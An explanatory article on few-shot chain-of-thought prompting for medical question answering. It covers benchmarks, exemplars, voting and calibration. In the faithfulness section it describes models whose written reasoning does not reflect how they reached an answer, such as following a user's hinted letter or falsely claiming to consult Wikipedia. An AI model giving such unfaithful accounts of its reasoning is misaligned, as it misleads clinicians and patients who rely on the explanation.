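# Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting for medical question answering, and how far its answers and reasoning can be relied on

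## What are few-shot chain-of-thought prompts and medical question answering?

In medical question answering, a computer program is given a medical question and its answer is judged. Researchers have mostly used multiple-choice exam questions, because a script can mark thousands of answers against a key. A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt is one way to put such a question to a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The prompt contains several solved medical questions, called exemplars, each with its reasoning written out, and ends with a new question for the model to solve the same way. "Few-shot" means that the prompt has several exemplars, and "zero-shot" means that it has none. The chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer.

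*Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), one of the first studies of chain-of-thought prompting in medicine, includes a short case in the style of the US medical licensing exam. An eleven-month-old baby has a fever of 39°C and cries constantly. Physical examination and laboratory tests find nothing. Five days after the fever ends, a short-lived rash appears. The candidate has to pick the most likely diagnosis from (A) roseola, (B) erythema infectiosum, (C) rubella and (D) Kawasaki disease. The correct answer is roseola. The paper's templates give three ways of presenting this case to a model.

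| Prompt | Before the case | After the case | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | "Among A through D, the answer is" | A letter |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Nothing | "Let's think step by step" | Reasoning, then a letter |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Solved questions with written reasoning | "Let's think step by step" | Reasoning modelled on the exemplars, then a letter |

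The direct prompt ends mid-sentence, and a letter is the natural continuation. The zero-shot cue has no medical content. With this cue, the model first writes its reasoning, then the researchers' script adds "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is" and the model completes the sentence.

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), the Google paper that introduced the medical model Med-PaLM, includes a few-shot prompt for MedQA with five worked examples. One concerns a 44-year-old man with a sore throat, a dry cough, a runny nose and a headache. The explanation below the answer options favours rhinovirus based on his symptoms. It discounts Epstein-Barr virus because that would cause swollen lymph nodes, which he doesn't have, and *Mycoplasma* because his lungs are clear. The last line gives the letter of the correct option. When this prompt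 is placed before the baby's case, a model will tend to write a similar short paragraph, matching the findings to one diagnosis and arguing against the others.

### How exemplars steer a model without retraining it

A language model's behaviour depends on its prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Liévin and colleagues write the probability that a model will continue a prompt y with the text z as p<sub>θ</sub>(z | y), where θ stands for the weights. Fine-tuning, the older way of adapting a model to a task, changes θ by training the model further on examples. Few-shot prompting adds exemplars to y without changing θ, so its effect lasts only as long as the exemplars stay in the prompt.

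This also limits what exemplars can do. An exemplar about a sore throat contains no facts about roseola, so whatever the model writes about roseola has to come from its training. The exemplar supplies only a format for the answer, a way of working through the question, and any medical facts in its own text.

Med-PaLM falls between prompting and fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues built it on Flan-PaLM, keeping that model's 540 billion weights fixed but training 1.84 million extra parameters that act as a learned prefix to the written prompt. Their main multiple-choice scores came from Flan-PaLM with written prompts alone.

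The standard form of few-shot prompting dates from 2020, when Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3, then a very large model, could learn new tasks from a handful of demonstrations, each a plain pair of input and output. According to Singhal and colleagues, larger models gained more from demonstrations than from instructions alone. In 2022 Wei and colleagues added a worked solution between the question and answer in each demonstration, which greatly improved performance on mathematics problems if the model was big enough. Kojima and colleagues then replaced the demonstrations with the sentence "Let's think step by step". Medical researchers adopted both methods within months. It was not obvious that the gains would carry over, since medical exam questions often require recalling one fact rather than working through a series of steps, as mathematics problems do.

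Reasoning models have since made the cue largely unnecessary, because their developers train them to write a long chain of thought without being asked. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as solving problems through many intermediate steps. Its main example of the training method is DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

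### The four usual test sets

Most studies score prompts by accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's final answer matches the answer key. What an accuracy figure means depends on the number of questions and the score expected from blind guessing. Liévin and colleagues treat each question as a coin toss with success rate a, which gives a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/N) for N questions. The last column below gives this error at 50% accuracy, where it is largest.

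| Test set | Test questions | Format | Chance score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | 1,273 | Four options | 25% | 1.4 points |
| MedMCQA | 6,150 | Four options | 25% | 0.6 points |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Yes, no or maybe | 33.3% | 2.2 points |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | 1,089 | Four options | 25% | 1.5 points |

A gap of one or two points between two prompts on PubMedQA can easily be luck.

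Papers in this field cite **MedQA** most readily because its questions resemble those on the exams US doctors must pass to practise. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 English questions from real and mock licensing exams, along with larger Chinese-language sets. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient at length and ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or the next test. The average question is about 117 words long. To stay within fair-use law, the team shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each English question, which left four. A five-option version also circulates, with a chance score of 20%. In the four-option version, the correct answers are spread slightly unevenly. Liévin and colleagues counted 353 of the 1,273 test questions with A as the correct answer, so a program that always chose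 A would score 27.7%. They put the human passing score at about 60% and an expert's score at 87%.

**MedMCQA** is far larger, and its questions are much shorter, at around 13 words. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 questions across 21 subjects from India's entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. The training questions come from mock exams and online practice tests. The test questions come from one real exam, that of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, and the 4,183 development questions come from another, the national NEET PG. The questions cover nearly every subject of a medical degree, and many test plain recall, such as the age at which routine mammography starts. Test scores require an official submission, so Liévin and colleagues took most of theirs from a sample of 1,000 development questions. MedMCQA scores in different papers may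 therefore use different questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks for language models, still includes the dataset.

**PubMedQA** tests how well a model interprets research. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took its questions from the titles of journal articles, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model receives the abstract without its conclusion and has to answer yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 questions, half of which usually serve as the test set. Because the abstract supplies the evidence, the task depends less on remembered medical knowledge than the exam datasets do. Some researchers now remove the abstract. *SEMA-RAG* does so to test whether a system can find the evidence itself, which makes the task much harder, although its name is nearly the same.

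**MMLU** is a general exam benchmark with 57 subjects, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. Singhal and colleagues chose the six closest to medicine: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. The questions vary a great deal in level, from an anatomy question about which structure controls body temperature, sleep and appetite to professional medicine questions that describe patients in the style of the licensing exam. The same 1,089 questions still appear in research from 2026, including *SEMA-RAG*, a study of a system that looks up medical evidence before it answers.

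Medical question answering also covers questions that patients type into a search engine, which have no answer options and no single correct wording. Singhal and colleagues compiled 3,375 of these and had clinicians and lay readers grade a sample of the answers. Grading by hand is slow, which is a large part of why most studies use the four sets above despite their known errors.

### Accuracy, soundness and faithfulness

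An accuracy score measures only whether the model chose the right answer letter. The written reasoning can also be judged on soundness, which is whether it is medically and logically correct, and on faithfulness, which is whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model can have any one of accuracy, soundness and faithfulness without the other two.

In one case from Liévin and colleagues, a model answered a medical question correctly but reasoned wrongly. A six-year-old African-American boy has severe pain and swelling in both hands and wrists. He is pale and jaundiced, and he has had two similar attacks before. The question is what kind of mutation fits his condition. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, attributed the pallor and jaundice to dehydration and concluded that the boy had a chronic inflammatory condition such as arthritis or inflammatory bowel disease. It then gave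 the correct answer, "missense mutation". The boy has sickle cell disease, which the model never mentioned. The disease comes from a change of one DNA letter that swaps one amino acid in haemoglobin. The answer would earn full marks on the exam, but a doctor who acted on the reasoning would treat the wrong disease.

Reasoning can also be only partly sound. For the baby with the rash, the same model was prompted to reason in the style of Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each diagnosis based on the findings. It gave all four diseases a prior probability of 1/4, assigned likelihoods of 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and multiplied. Roseola ranked first with a "posterior probability" of 3/16. A reader could easily take this for a real calculation, and the ranking does follow from the numbers, but the four posteriors add up to 13/32 instead of 1, and nothing in the case supplies the likelihoods.

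A hypothetical variant of the sickle cell case shows how an explanation can be unfaithful. Suppose the model had correctly explained that recurrent painful swelling of the hands, with pallor and jaundice, points to sickle cell disease, which comes from a missense mutation, so the answer is C. Suppose also that the person asking had added "I think it's C", and that the model would have answered C because of that remark, whatever its explanation said. The answer would be accurate and the reasoning sound, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the reasoning played no part in producing the answer. A preference for a particular letter could have the same effect. InstructGPT showed such a preference under the direct prompt, choosing D for 414 of the MedQA test questions when D was correct for only 265.

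Exemplars can even introduce unfaithful text. All five explanations in Singhal and colleagues' MedQA prompt begin "We refer to Wikipedia articles on medicine for help", but the prompt contains no such articles. If a model copies this sentence into its own answer, the sentence is false because the model did not consult any articles, although some of its knowledge may well come from the Wikipedia text in its training data.

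The difference between soundness and faithfulness matters because someone checking a medical answer in practice has no answer key, and the written reasoning is often the main thing they can check. A clinician can judge whether the reasoning is sound by reading it, and would probably object to jaundice being listed as a sign of dehydration. But reading the reasoning does not show whether it is faithful, because the flawless sickle cell explanation would look the same whether or not it had determined the answer.

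How much this matters depends on the reader. A haematologist who can verify every step of that explanation has good grounds for accepting "missense", wherever the model got it from. A patient, or a doctor working outside their field, usually can't do this, and is more likely to trust the answer because the explanation looks like a thorough record of what the model took into account. If the answer came from a hint in the question, that trust is misplaced, and the model may follow a wrong hint about the next patient and write an equally thorough explanation for the wrong answer.

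## How is a medical reasoning prompt built, and how is an answer taken from it?

To build a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, a researcher chooses the exemplars, writes out the reasoning for each, and specifies how the model should word its answer. The researcher then runs the prompt one or more times and converts the output into a single answer letter. Choices at every step can change the score, and some also affect how far a reader should trust the written reasoning.

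Researchers worked out most of this procedure between 2022 and 2024, on models that newer ones have since replaced. In 2022, Liévin and colleagues gave five-exemplar prompts to Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. The same year, Singhal and colleagues wrote prompts with clinicians and ran them on Flan-PaLM. Google's next medical model, Med-PaLM 2 (2023), added a second stage in which the model revises its own drafts. Later in 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, by Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, introduced Medprompt, which has GPT-4 write the reasoning for its own exemplars. *OpenMedLM* (Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues, 2024) applied the same ideas to open models, whose weights anyone can download.

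| System | Exemplars | Who wrote their reasoning | Runs per question | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex prompts, 2022 | Five, the same for every question | People | 100 | Vote shares as a confidence estimate |
| Flan-PaLM prompts, 2022 | Three to five, the same for every question | Researchers and clinicians | 11 | Clinicians' help with the prompts |
| Med-PaLM 2, 2023 | Written by experts | Experts | Up to 44, in two stages | Revision of the model's own drafts |
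| Medprompt, 2023 | The most similar training questions | GPT-4 | About a tenth as many as Med-PaLM 2 | Automatic exemplars, shuffled options |
| OpenMedLM, 2024 | The five most similar training questions | GPT-4 | 5 | The same methods on open models |

### Choosing the exemplars

The simplest method puts the same few solved examples before every test question. Liévin and colleagues took the explanations for their examples from the datasets where they could. MedMCQA comes with explanations, and each PubMedQA question has a long answer that can serve as one. MedQA has neither, so they borrowed five explanations that Chung and colleagues had published for the licensing-exam questions in MMLU. Singhal and colleagues worked with a panel of clinicians to find good examples, and made a separate prompt for each dataset. Most of their prompts had five examples, but the PubMedQA prompt had three because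 each one has to include an abstract and prompt length is limited.

With so few exemplars, chance patterns in their answers can matter. In the chain-of-thought prompt for MedQA, the correct answers are C, D, D, D and D, in that order. In the one for PubMedQA, all three answers are "no". A model that picks up the exemplars' format could also become biased towards D or "no". Exemplars can shift how often a model chooses each letter, but when Liévin and colleagues tested this on Codex, the shift was an improvement. With a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, Codex chose D for 423 of the 1,273 MedQA questions. With five exemplars, it chose D for 315, much closer to the 265 for which D was correct.

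A fixed set of exemplars also can't suit every question. An exemplar about a runner's ribs is little help with a question about a baby's rash. Medprompt therefore picks new exemplars for each test question. It uses an embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, to convert every question into a vector, a long list of numbers. Questions with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, u·v / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when they point the same way. Medprompt takes the k training questions closest to the test question as exemplars. For the baby with the rash, these might be other cases of feverish children.

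Nori and colleagues present this as a cheap alternative to fine-tuning, since it uses the same training questions. It still needs a large stock of solved questions. MedQA has about 10,000 and MedMCQA more than 180,000, but a hospital with a new kind of question may have none.

Maharjan and colleagues measured the effect of choosing exemplars by similarity. They ran Yi 34B, an open model from 01.AI, with five random exemplars and then with the five training questions most similar to the test question. Both prompts included written reasoning.

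| Test set | Random exemplars | Similar exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 66.6% | 69.5% |
| MedMCQA | 59.2% | 65.7% |
| PubMedQA | 68.2% | 72.4% |
| MMLU, nine subjects | 75.2% | 78.7% |

All four scores rose, but part of the gain could come from better explanations rather than similarity, because the team describes discarding explanations with wrong answers only for the similar exemplars. A similar question may help by demonstrating a useful line of reasoning, or simply by containing the fact needed to answer the test question. The largest gain came on MedMCQA, which has by far the largest training set and many questions of plain recall, so facts in the exemplars could well account for some of it.

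### Writing the reasoning

Many hand-written exemplars, such as the one about the man with the sore throat, compare the answer options. This only works when a question has options. The exemplars in ClinicR, a 2024 prompt for questions without them, instead build up from the patient's findings to an answer.

Some exemplars contain weak reasoning despite the clinicians' involvement. In another MedQA exemplar from Singhal and colleagues, a woman whose husband died eight months ago is sad, sleeps badly and has lost her appetite. She now also checks her door lock five times before leaving the house and counts out exactly five pieces of toilet paper. The question is which neurotransmitter drug treatment should target, and the answer is serotonin. The explanation relies only on her mood, appetite and sleep. It omits the checking and counting, which point to obsessive-compulsive disorder and are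 the best reason for choosing a drug that acts on serotonin.

The PubMedQA exemplars have a different weakness. Their explanations state the finding without showing how to get to it from the abstract. They read like the studies' own conclusions, and one includes the phrase "We observed that".

Clinicians' answers were also used to train Med-PaLM. Five clinicians wrote answers to questions from the public and dropped any question they felt unable to answer ideally. Singhal and colleagues trained the learned prefix on the remaining 40 questions and answers. In a preliminary experiment, they also trained a prefix on exam questions. The resulting model scored 67.2% on MedQA, about the same as the 67.6% that Flan-PaLM reached with written prompts alone.

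Writing explanations by hand is impractical when the exemplars change with every test question, because any of thousands of training questions may appear in a prompt. Medprompt uses GPT-4 to write them instead. GPT-4 receives a training question and its answer options in a template, and must write step-by-step reasoning followed by a final answer. Medprompt keeps the explanation only if that answer matches the answer key.

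Maharjan and colleagues used the same check in OpenMedLM. GPT-4 had up to three tries at each training question, and if it failed every time, they used the next most similar question instead. GPT-4 generated the explanations, while open models answered the test questions, so OpenMedLM's results show what an open model can do with help from a stronger proprietary one.

The check covers only the answer letter, so false reasoning passes if it ends on the correct option. InstructGPT's answer to the sickle cell question, which got to "missense mutation" by way of arthritis and bowel disease, would have passed. Repeated tries make such passes more likely. A model that guessed blindly among four options would pass 25% of the time with one try, but about 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³) with three. GPT-4 does far better than guessing on most exam questions, but on the ones it usually gets wrong, three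 tries give a bad explanation more chances to reach the correct letter by luck and get into the prompt.

An example that Nori and colleagues chose to show the quality of GPT-4's explanations appears to have this fault. A 22-year-old marathon runner has pain in his right ribs, and the examination finds an "exhalation dysfunction" at ribs 4 and 5, which in osteopathy means that they do not rise properly when he breathes in. The question is which muscle would help to correct this, and the answer is the pectoralis minor, which runs from ribs 3 to 5 up to the shoulder blade.

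The expert-written explanation gives just one reason, that this muscle is the only one of the four options that starts from those ribs. GPT-4's explanation is longer and looks more thorough. It adds that the muscle can pull the ribs down during exhalation when the shoulder blade is fixed. According to anatomy textbooks, the pectoralis minor instead lifts the ribs when the shoulder blade is fixed, and this patient needs the ribs lifted. GPT-4 picked the right muscle but gave a reason that, if true, would make it a poor choice.

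Faulty exemplars may reduce accuracy only slightly, because much of what an exemplar supplies is format. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the exemplars are medically correct. The model may still copy their faults into the reasoning that a clinician later reads.

### Fixing the wording and extracting a letter

A short instruction usually comes before the exemplars. For MedQA, Singhal and colleagues told Flan-PaLM to solve the questions "in a step-by-step fashion" and to give a single option as the final answer. For PubMedQA, they also told it to consider the strength of the scientific evidence. It is easy to vary such instructions and read too much into the results.

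Liévin and colleagues compared 30 zero-shot prompts for InstructGPT on 100 MedQA validation questions. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 48%. "Let's derive the differential diagnosis step by step" tied for the highest score, while "Let's think step by step" scored 40%. Because the standard error with only 100 questions is about 5 points, the team then tested five of the prompts on the full test set. There, "Let's think step by step" was the most accurate of the five, at 47.1%, and the differential-diagnosis prompt was the least accurate, at 45.1%, though this two-point difference could also be due to chance.

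A prompt chosen because it scored best on a small set of questions will tend to look better than it is. The same can happen with a large test set if researchers keep adjusting the prompt until the score goes up. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset and did not examine it until the final test. Medprompt did slightly better on these questions than on the rest, which suggests that they had not tuned it too closely to the questions they could see. Maharjan and colleagues also tried several instructions and kept those that scored best, but they do not describe setting aside questions for a final test.

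The exemplars also show the model how to end its reply. Singhal and colleagues ended theirs with a line like "Answer: (D)", so a script can extract the letter if the model copies the format. Liévin and colleagues ended theirs with "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is", the same words their script adds after zero-shot reasoning.

Adding that sentence makes the model give a letter even if its reasoning hasn't reached one. In one of their MedQA examples, a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia has a fever after chemotherapy, and the question is which factor most strongly indicates a poor prognosis. InstructGPT went through his age, his chromosomal abnormality, his fever and his initial symptoms, and wrote that "All of these factors indicate a poor prognosis". It then completed the added sentence with B, the chromosomal abnormality, which is correct, although its reasoning had not ranked the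 factors. With two other wordings of the prompt, the model chose the boy's age.

A medical expert on the research team reviewed 50 of InstructGPT's reasoning chains, 34 of which led to wrong answers, and judged that 47% of those 34 failed to narrow the question down to one option. In these cases, a reader can infer little about the reasoning from the final answer letter.

Without exemplars, Codex also often repeated itself. In response to a question about a woman in labour, it wrote "This means that she is at risk for HIV" after each of several findings, then started again from the beginning. The added sentence still produced the answer D, which happened to be correct. Using five exemplars avoided this repetition, perhaps partly because they showed the model where an explanation should stop.

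Sometimes a model's reply contains no usable answer letter. When InstructGPT was asked which disease the contraceptive pill makes less likely, one of its chains rejected all four options and ended with "none of the above". Researchers need a rule for such replies. Maharjan and colleagues gave Yi 34B up to five attempts to produce a recognisable option and marked the question wrong if none succeeded. They also capped replies at around the length of the exemplars' explanations, to save memory and time. A cap that is too low can cut off a chain before it reaches the answer, so a model may lose marks for a long reply even when its medical reasoning is correct.

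### Sampling several chains and taking a vote

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or fragment of a word, and selecting one. A setting called temperature controls the selection. At a temperature of zero, the model always selects the most probable word, so the same prompt should give the same chain each time. At higher temperatures, it selects less probable words more often, so repeated runs give different chains and sometimes different answers. Liévin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for Codex, and Maharjan and colleagues 0.4 for Yi 34B.

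Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines these runs by taking the most frequent answer. If chain i ends in answer a<sub>i</sub>, the vote share of option x over k chains is

s(x) = (1/k) · Σ<sub>i=1…k</sub> 1[a<sub>i</sub> = x]

where 1[a<sub>i</sub> = x] equals 1 if the chain ended in x and 0 if it didn't. The final answer is the option with the largest s(x), which doesn't have to be a majority. Singhal and colleagues argue that this suits medicine because several lines of reasoning may lead to the correct answer. The method works well when mistaken chains scatter across different wrong options.

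Suppose a model's chains reach the correct option 45% of the time and the three wrong options 25%, 20% and 10% of the time. A single chain is more likely to be wrong than right. But across enough chains, the correct option is almost always the most common answer, because no wrong option is reached more than 25% of the time.

Now suppose that 50% of the chains reach one particular wrong option, 30% reach the correct one, and the other two wrong options get 15% and 5%. A single chain has a 30% chance of being right. Voting removes most of that chance, because the leading wrong option wins more reliably as the model writes more chains. The table gives the chance that the final answer is correct, assuming independent chains and random tie-breaking. The figures for 100 chains are approximate.

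| Most likely answer | One chain | Five chains | 100 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option, at 45% | 45% | 58% | 99% |
| A wrong option, at 50% | 30% | 27% | 1% |

Voting makes the model give its most common answer more consistently, but it adds no medical knowledge. Over a test set, it raises accuracy if the gains on questions where the most common answer is correct outweigh the losses on questions where it is wrong. In published scores, voting has usually been more accurate than a single chain.

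| Model and test set | Chains in the vote | One chain | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, MedQA | 100 | 56.2% | 60.2% |
| Codex, MedMCQA | 100 | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| Codex, PubMedQA | 100 | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Flan-PaLM, MedQA | 11 | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| Flan-PaLM, MedMCQA | 11 | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Flan-PaLM, PubMedQA | 11 | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| Llama-2 70B, MedQA | 50 | 57.4% | 62.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B, MedQA | 100 | 50.8% | 50.4% |
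| Yi 34B, MedQA | 5, options shuffled | 69.5% | 72.6% |

The Codex, Llama-2 and Vicuna figures come from Liévin and colleagues, the Flan-PaLM figures from Singhal and colleagues, and the Yi 34B figures from Maharjan and colleagues. The gains on MedQA and MedMCQA are mostly well beyond the standard error. The changes for Codex and Flan-PaLM on PubMedQA, one up and one down, are small enough to be noise on 500 questions. Vicuna, a small open model, gained nothing from 100 chains, possibly because its wrong answers were too consistent for a vote to correct. These figures don't show whether written reasoning beats direct answering.

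A vote can also be stable without being right. Singhal and colleagues repeated their MedQA evaluation four times and found a variance of only 0.078 in the results. One would expect this when a vote selects the model's most common answer to each question, even if that answer is wrong.

Some of those mistakes come from the order of the options rather than the medical content, and a better procedure can reduce them. Liévin and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 defaulted to A or D when it could not work out an answer, and suggested shuffling the options. Medprompt and OpenMedLM both do this between samples. The script has to record which option each letter stood for in each run, so that it counts votes for "roseola" rather than for A.

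A small example shows why shuffling the options can help. Suppose a model picks whichever option is at D in 40% of its chains. In the rest it chooses by content, reaching the correct option in 35% of all chains and one wrong option in 25%. If the order never changes and a third option is at D, that option wins with 40% of the vote. If the order changes at random, the 40% spreads evenly over the four options, adding 10 points to each. The correct option then wins with 45%, against 35% for its closest rival. Shuffling can't help when the model prefers a wrong option for its content, because the model will still prefer that option in any position.

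Med-PaLM 2 adds a revision step before the vote, in a method called ensemble refinement. The model first writes several chains for a question. It then receives these drafts with the question and writes a revised explanation and answer. It repeats this second step several times, and a vote over the revised answers decides the final one. In principle, revision can keep a good argument that appeared in only a few drafts and would be lost in a plain vote, but it can also repeat an error that most of the drafts share. The method takes up to 44 model calls per question by the count of Nori and colleagues, who made low cost a design aim for Medprompt. Sampling 100 chains per question, as was done with Codex, takes 127,300 chains for the MedQA test set alone, which would be hard to justify in routine use.

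### Vote shares as a measure of confidence

The vote share s(x) estimates how likely the model is to give answer x to a particular prompt, which can differ from how likely x is to be correct. A model is well calibrated if the two agree on average. For instance, among questions where the winning option has 70% of the votes, that option should be correct about 70% of the time.

Liévin and colleagues plotted vote share against accuracy for Codex, using five exemplars and 100 chains per question. They found Codex well calibrated overall, though less so on PubMedQA. Llama-2 also came close to being well calibrated on MedQA. This result is useful because anyone who can run the prompt repeatedly can calculate a vote share, without access to the model's internal probabilities. However, it rests on reading plots, and the paper gives no single number for how far vote share and accuracy differed.

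Singhal and colleagues tested using vote shares to withhold an answer when too few chains agreed on it. They sampled 41 chains from Flan-PaLM for each MedQA question. When the system withheld its answers to the 45% of questions with the least agreement, its accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%, which leaves roughly 120 wrong answers among about 700. Agreement between chains therefore did separate easier questions from harder ones, but the system also withheld many correct answers. If overall accuracy was near the 67.6% that Flan-PaLM reached with 11 chains, the model would have answered about half of the withheld questions correctly.

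In the earlier example where half of the chains reached the same wrong option, a vote over 100 chains returns that option almost every time. The vote share of about 50% would show a reader that the chains disagreed, but a system that displays only the winning letter leaves this out. A wrong option can also take 95% of the votes, in which case even the share would show little disagreement. This can happen when vote shares are well calibrated, since about one in twenty answers with a 95% share should be wrong, and the share can't show which ones.

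## Does asking for written reasoning make medical answers more accurate?

A few-shot chain-of-thought score can reflect three additions to a plain question: examples in the prompt, written reasoning before the answer, and a vote over several sampled answers. In tests that separate them, voting has produced most of the gain. Written reasoning alone has lowered the accuracy of single answers more often than it has raised it, at least in models not trained to reason. Examples have usually made little difference, with one large exception.

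Changes below are in percentage points unless marked as relative. A fall from 50% to 45% is 5 points, or 10% in relative terms.

### What the first studies found

Liévin and colleagues isolated the effect of written reasoning by testing InstructGPT without exemplars. They compared the direct prompt with five reasoning cues, then combined the answers from all six prompts by vote.

| Test set | Direct answer | Written reasoning, average of five cues | Vote over the six prompts |
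|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 46.0% | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| MedMCQA | 44.0% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| PubMedQA | 73.2% | 59.9% | 70.4% |

Asking for written reasoning made no difference to accuracy on MedQA and lowered it by 13 points on PubMedQA. The vote was more accurate than the average reasoning prompt on all three test sets, but more accurate than the direct prompt only on MedQA.

Singhal and colleagues made the same comparison on Flan-PaLM, with exemplars in both prompts. Exemplars with written reasoning did no better than plain question-and-answer exemplars on MedQA, MedMCQA or PubMedQA. Taking a vote over the answers from 11 reasoning chains beat the plain exemplars by more than 7 points on MedQA, so most of the gain behind the paper's 67.6% score there came from the vote. On PubMedQA the vote lowered accuracy. The paper's best PubMedQA score, 79.0%, is higher than either a single chain or the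 vote achieved, so it probably came from the plain exemplars.

Singhal and colleagues also tried exemplars with non-medical reasoning. They concluded from the results that such prompts prepare a model to work through a problem but do not give it new medical knowledge.

### Exemplars and reasoning measured separately

For *HEAD-QA v2*, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) collected 12,751 questions from ten years of Spanish exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing and four other health-related fields. They tested four open models with a direct prompt, with three exemplars that gave answers without reasoning, and with a request for brief reasoning but no exemplars. These are the scores on the English translation.

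| Model | Direct | Exemplars only | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.4% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6% | 69.8% | 67.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 56.2% |

Few-shot examples changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy in every model, and it also did so on the original Spanish questions.

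Results were much less stable in a test of MedGemma, Google's open medical model. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. Their main conditions were the four combinations of prompting with or without exemplars and with or without reasoning.

| | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 47.6% | 41.9% |
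| Three exemplars | 35.7% | 40.8% |

According to the abstract, chain of thought lowered accuracy by 5.7% and exemplars lowered it by 11.9%. These figures are percentage points; the relative losses are 12% and 25%.

The larger loss applies only to exemplars without reasoning. Adding exemplars to a prompt that already asked for reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the prompt already had exemplars. A claim that exemplars harm MedGemma is therefore incomplete without a description of the rest of the prompt.

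The exemplars seem to have lowered MedGemma's accuracy so much by biasing it toward option A. That option was correct for 32.2% of the questions, but MedGemma chose it for 45.9% of them under the direct prompt and for 76.0% after exemplars without reasoning. Its 35.7% accuracy with those exemplars was little better than the 32.2% it would have scored by always answering A. In 2022, five exemplars with reasoning had the opposite effect on Codex, making its choice of letters more even.

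Sadanandan and Behzadan also summarise this as a position-bias score, which rose from 0.14 to 0.47. They define it as the gap between how often the model chose a letter and how often that letter was correct, averaged over the four letters. With these questions, that definition can't give a value above about 0.39, even for a model that always picks the same letter. The 0.47 must therefore come from another calculation, and the letter counts are safer evidence.

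### Answers lost between the reasoning and the score

A marking script can more easily miss a model's answer when it has to find it within written reasoning. In HEAD-QA v2, the share of questions without a valid answer rose in every model when the prompt asked for reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.4% to 5.6%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points. If Correa-Guillén and colleagues counted unanswered questions as wrong, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 71% to 73%. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 70B also improved slightly, Mixtral stayed level and Mistral 7B still lost about a point. Much of the measured loss could therefore come from missing answers, but this doesn't prove that reasoning helped, because the unanswered questions may have been harder than the rest.

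Sadanandan and Behzadan rejected this explanation. Their script failed to find an answer in 2.1% of the replies with reasoning and 1.4% of the direct ones, far too small a difference to explain 5.7 points. But that count leaves out replies where the script picked the wrong letter. The script took the first valid letter it found, and the team limited every reply to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

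In one of the paper's examples, a six-month-old child has a thick, curd-like white patch inside the cheek, and the correct answer is D, candidiasis. MedGemma's reasoning begins with "A) Tuberculosis", described as rare in children, then turns to B. The reply reaches the 256-token limit before it gets to D, and the recorded answer is A, although MedGemma quite possibly never chose tuberculosis. The recorded answer is also A in the two other failures that the paper shows with their options.

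The team's alternative to generated answers gives another reason to suspect the procedure. They took whichever of the four letters MedGemma gave the highest probability of being the next token. This scored 51.8%, better than any of the prompts. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.5% by this method on 1,000 questions.

A second study of the same models supports the same conclusion. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, used another language model to judge whether each reply matched the answer key, even when the reply did not name a letter. On a mixed set of 7,663 questions, more than half of them from MedMCQA, the smaller MedGemma's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points when it was asked to reason, which is within the margin of error.

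Both studies also tested MedGemma on the same 1,000 PubMedQA questions, giving it the abstracts and asking for a direct answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan report 45.8% accuracy for the smaller version and 38.2% for the larger, while Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula report 73.1% and 74.7%. The models and questions were the same, so these differences of 27 and 36 points must come largely from how the prompts were worded and how the answers were marked. The 5.7-point loss on MedMCQA is much smaller than these differences, so it is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

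### MedGemma's sensitivity to option order and missing text

Sadanandan and Behzadan also reordered the answer options while keeping the direct prompt. The smaller MedGemma changed its answer on an average of 59.1% of questions across four kinds of reordering. Moving every option along by one place reduced accuracy from 47.6% to 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

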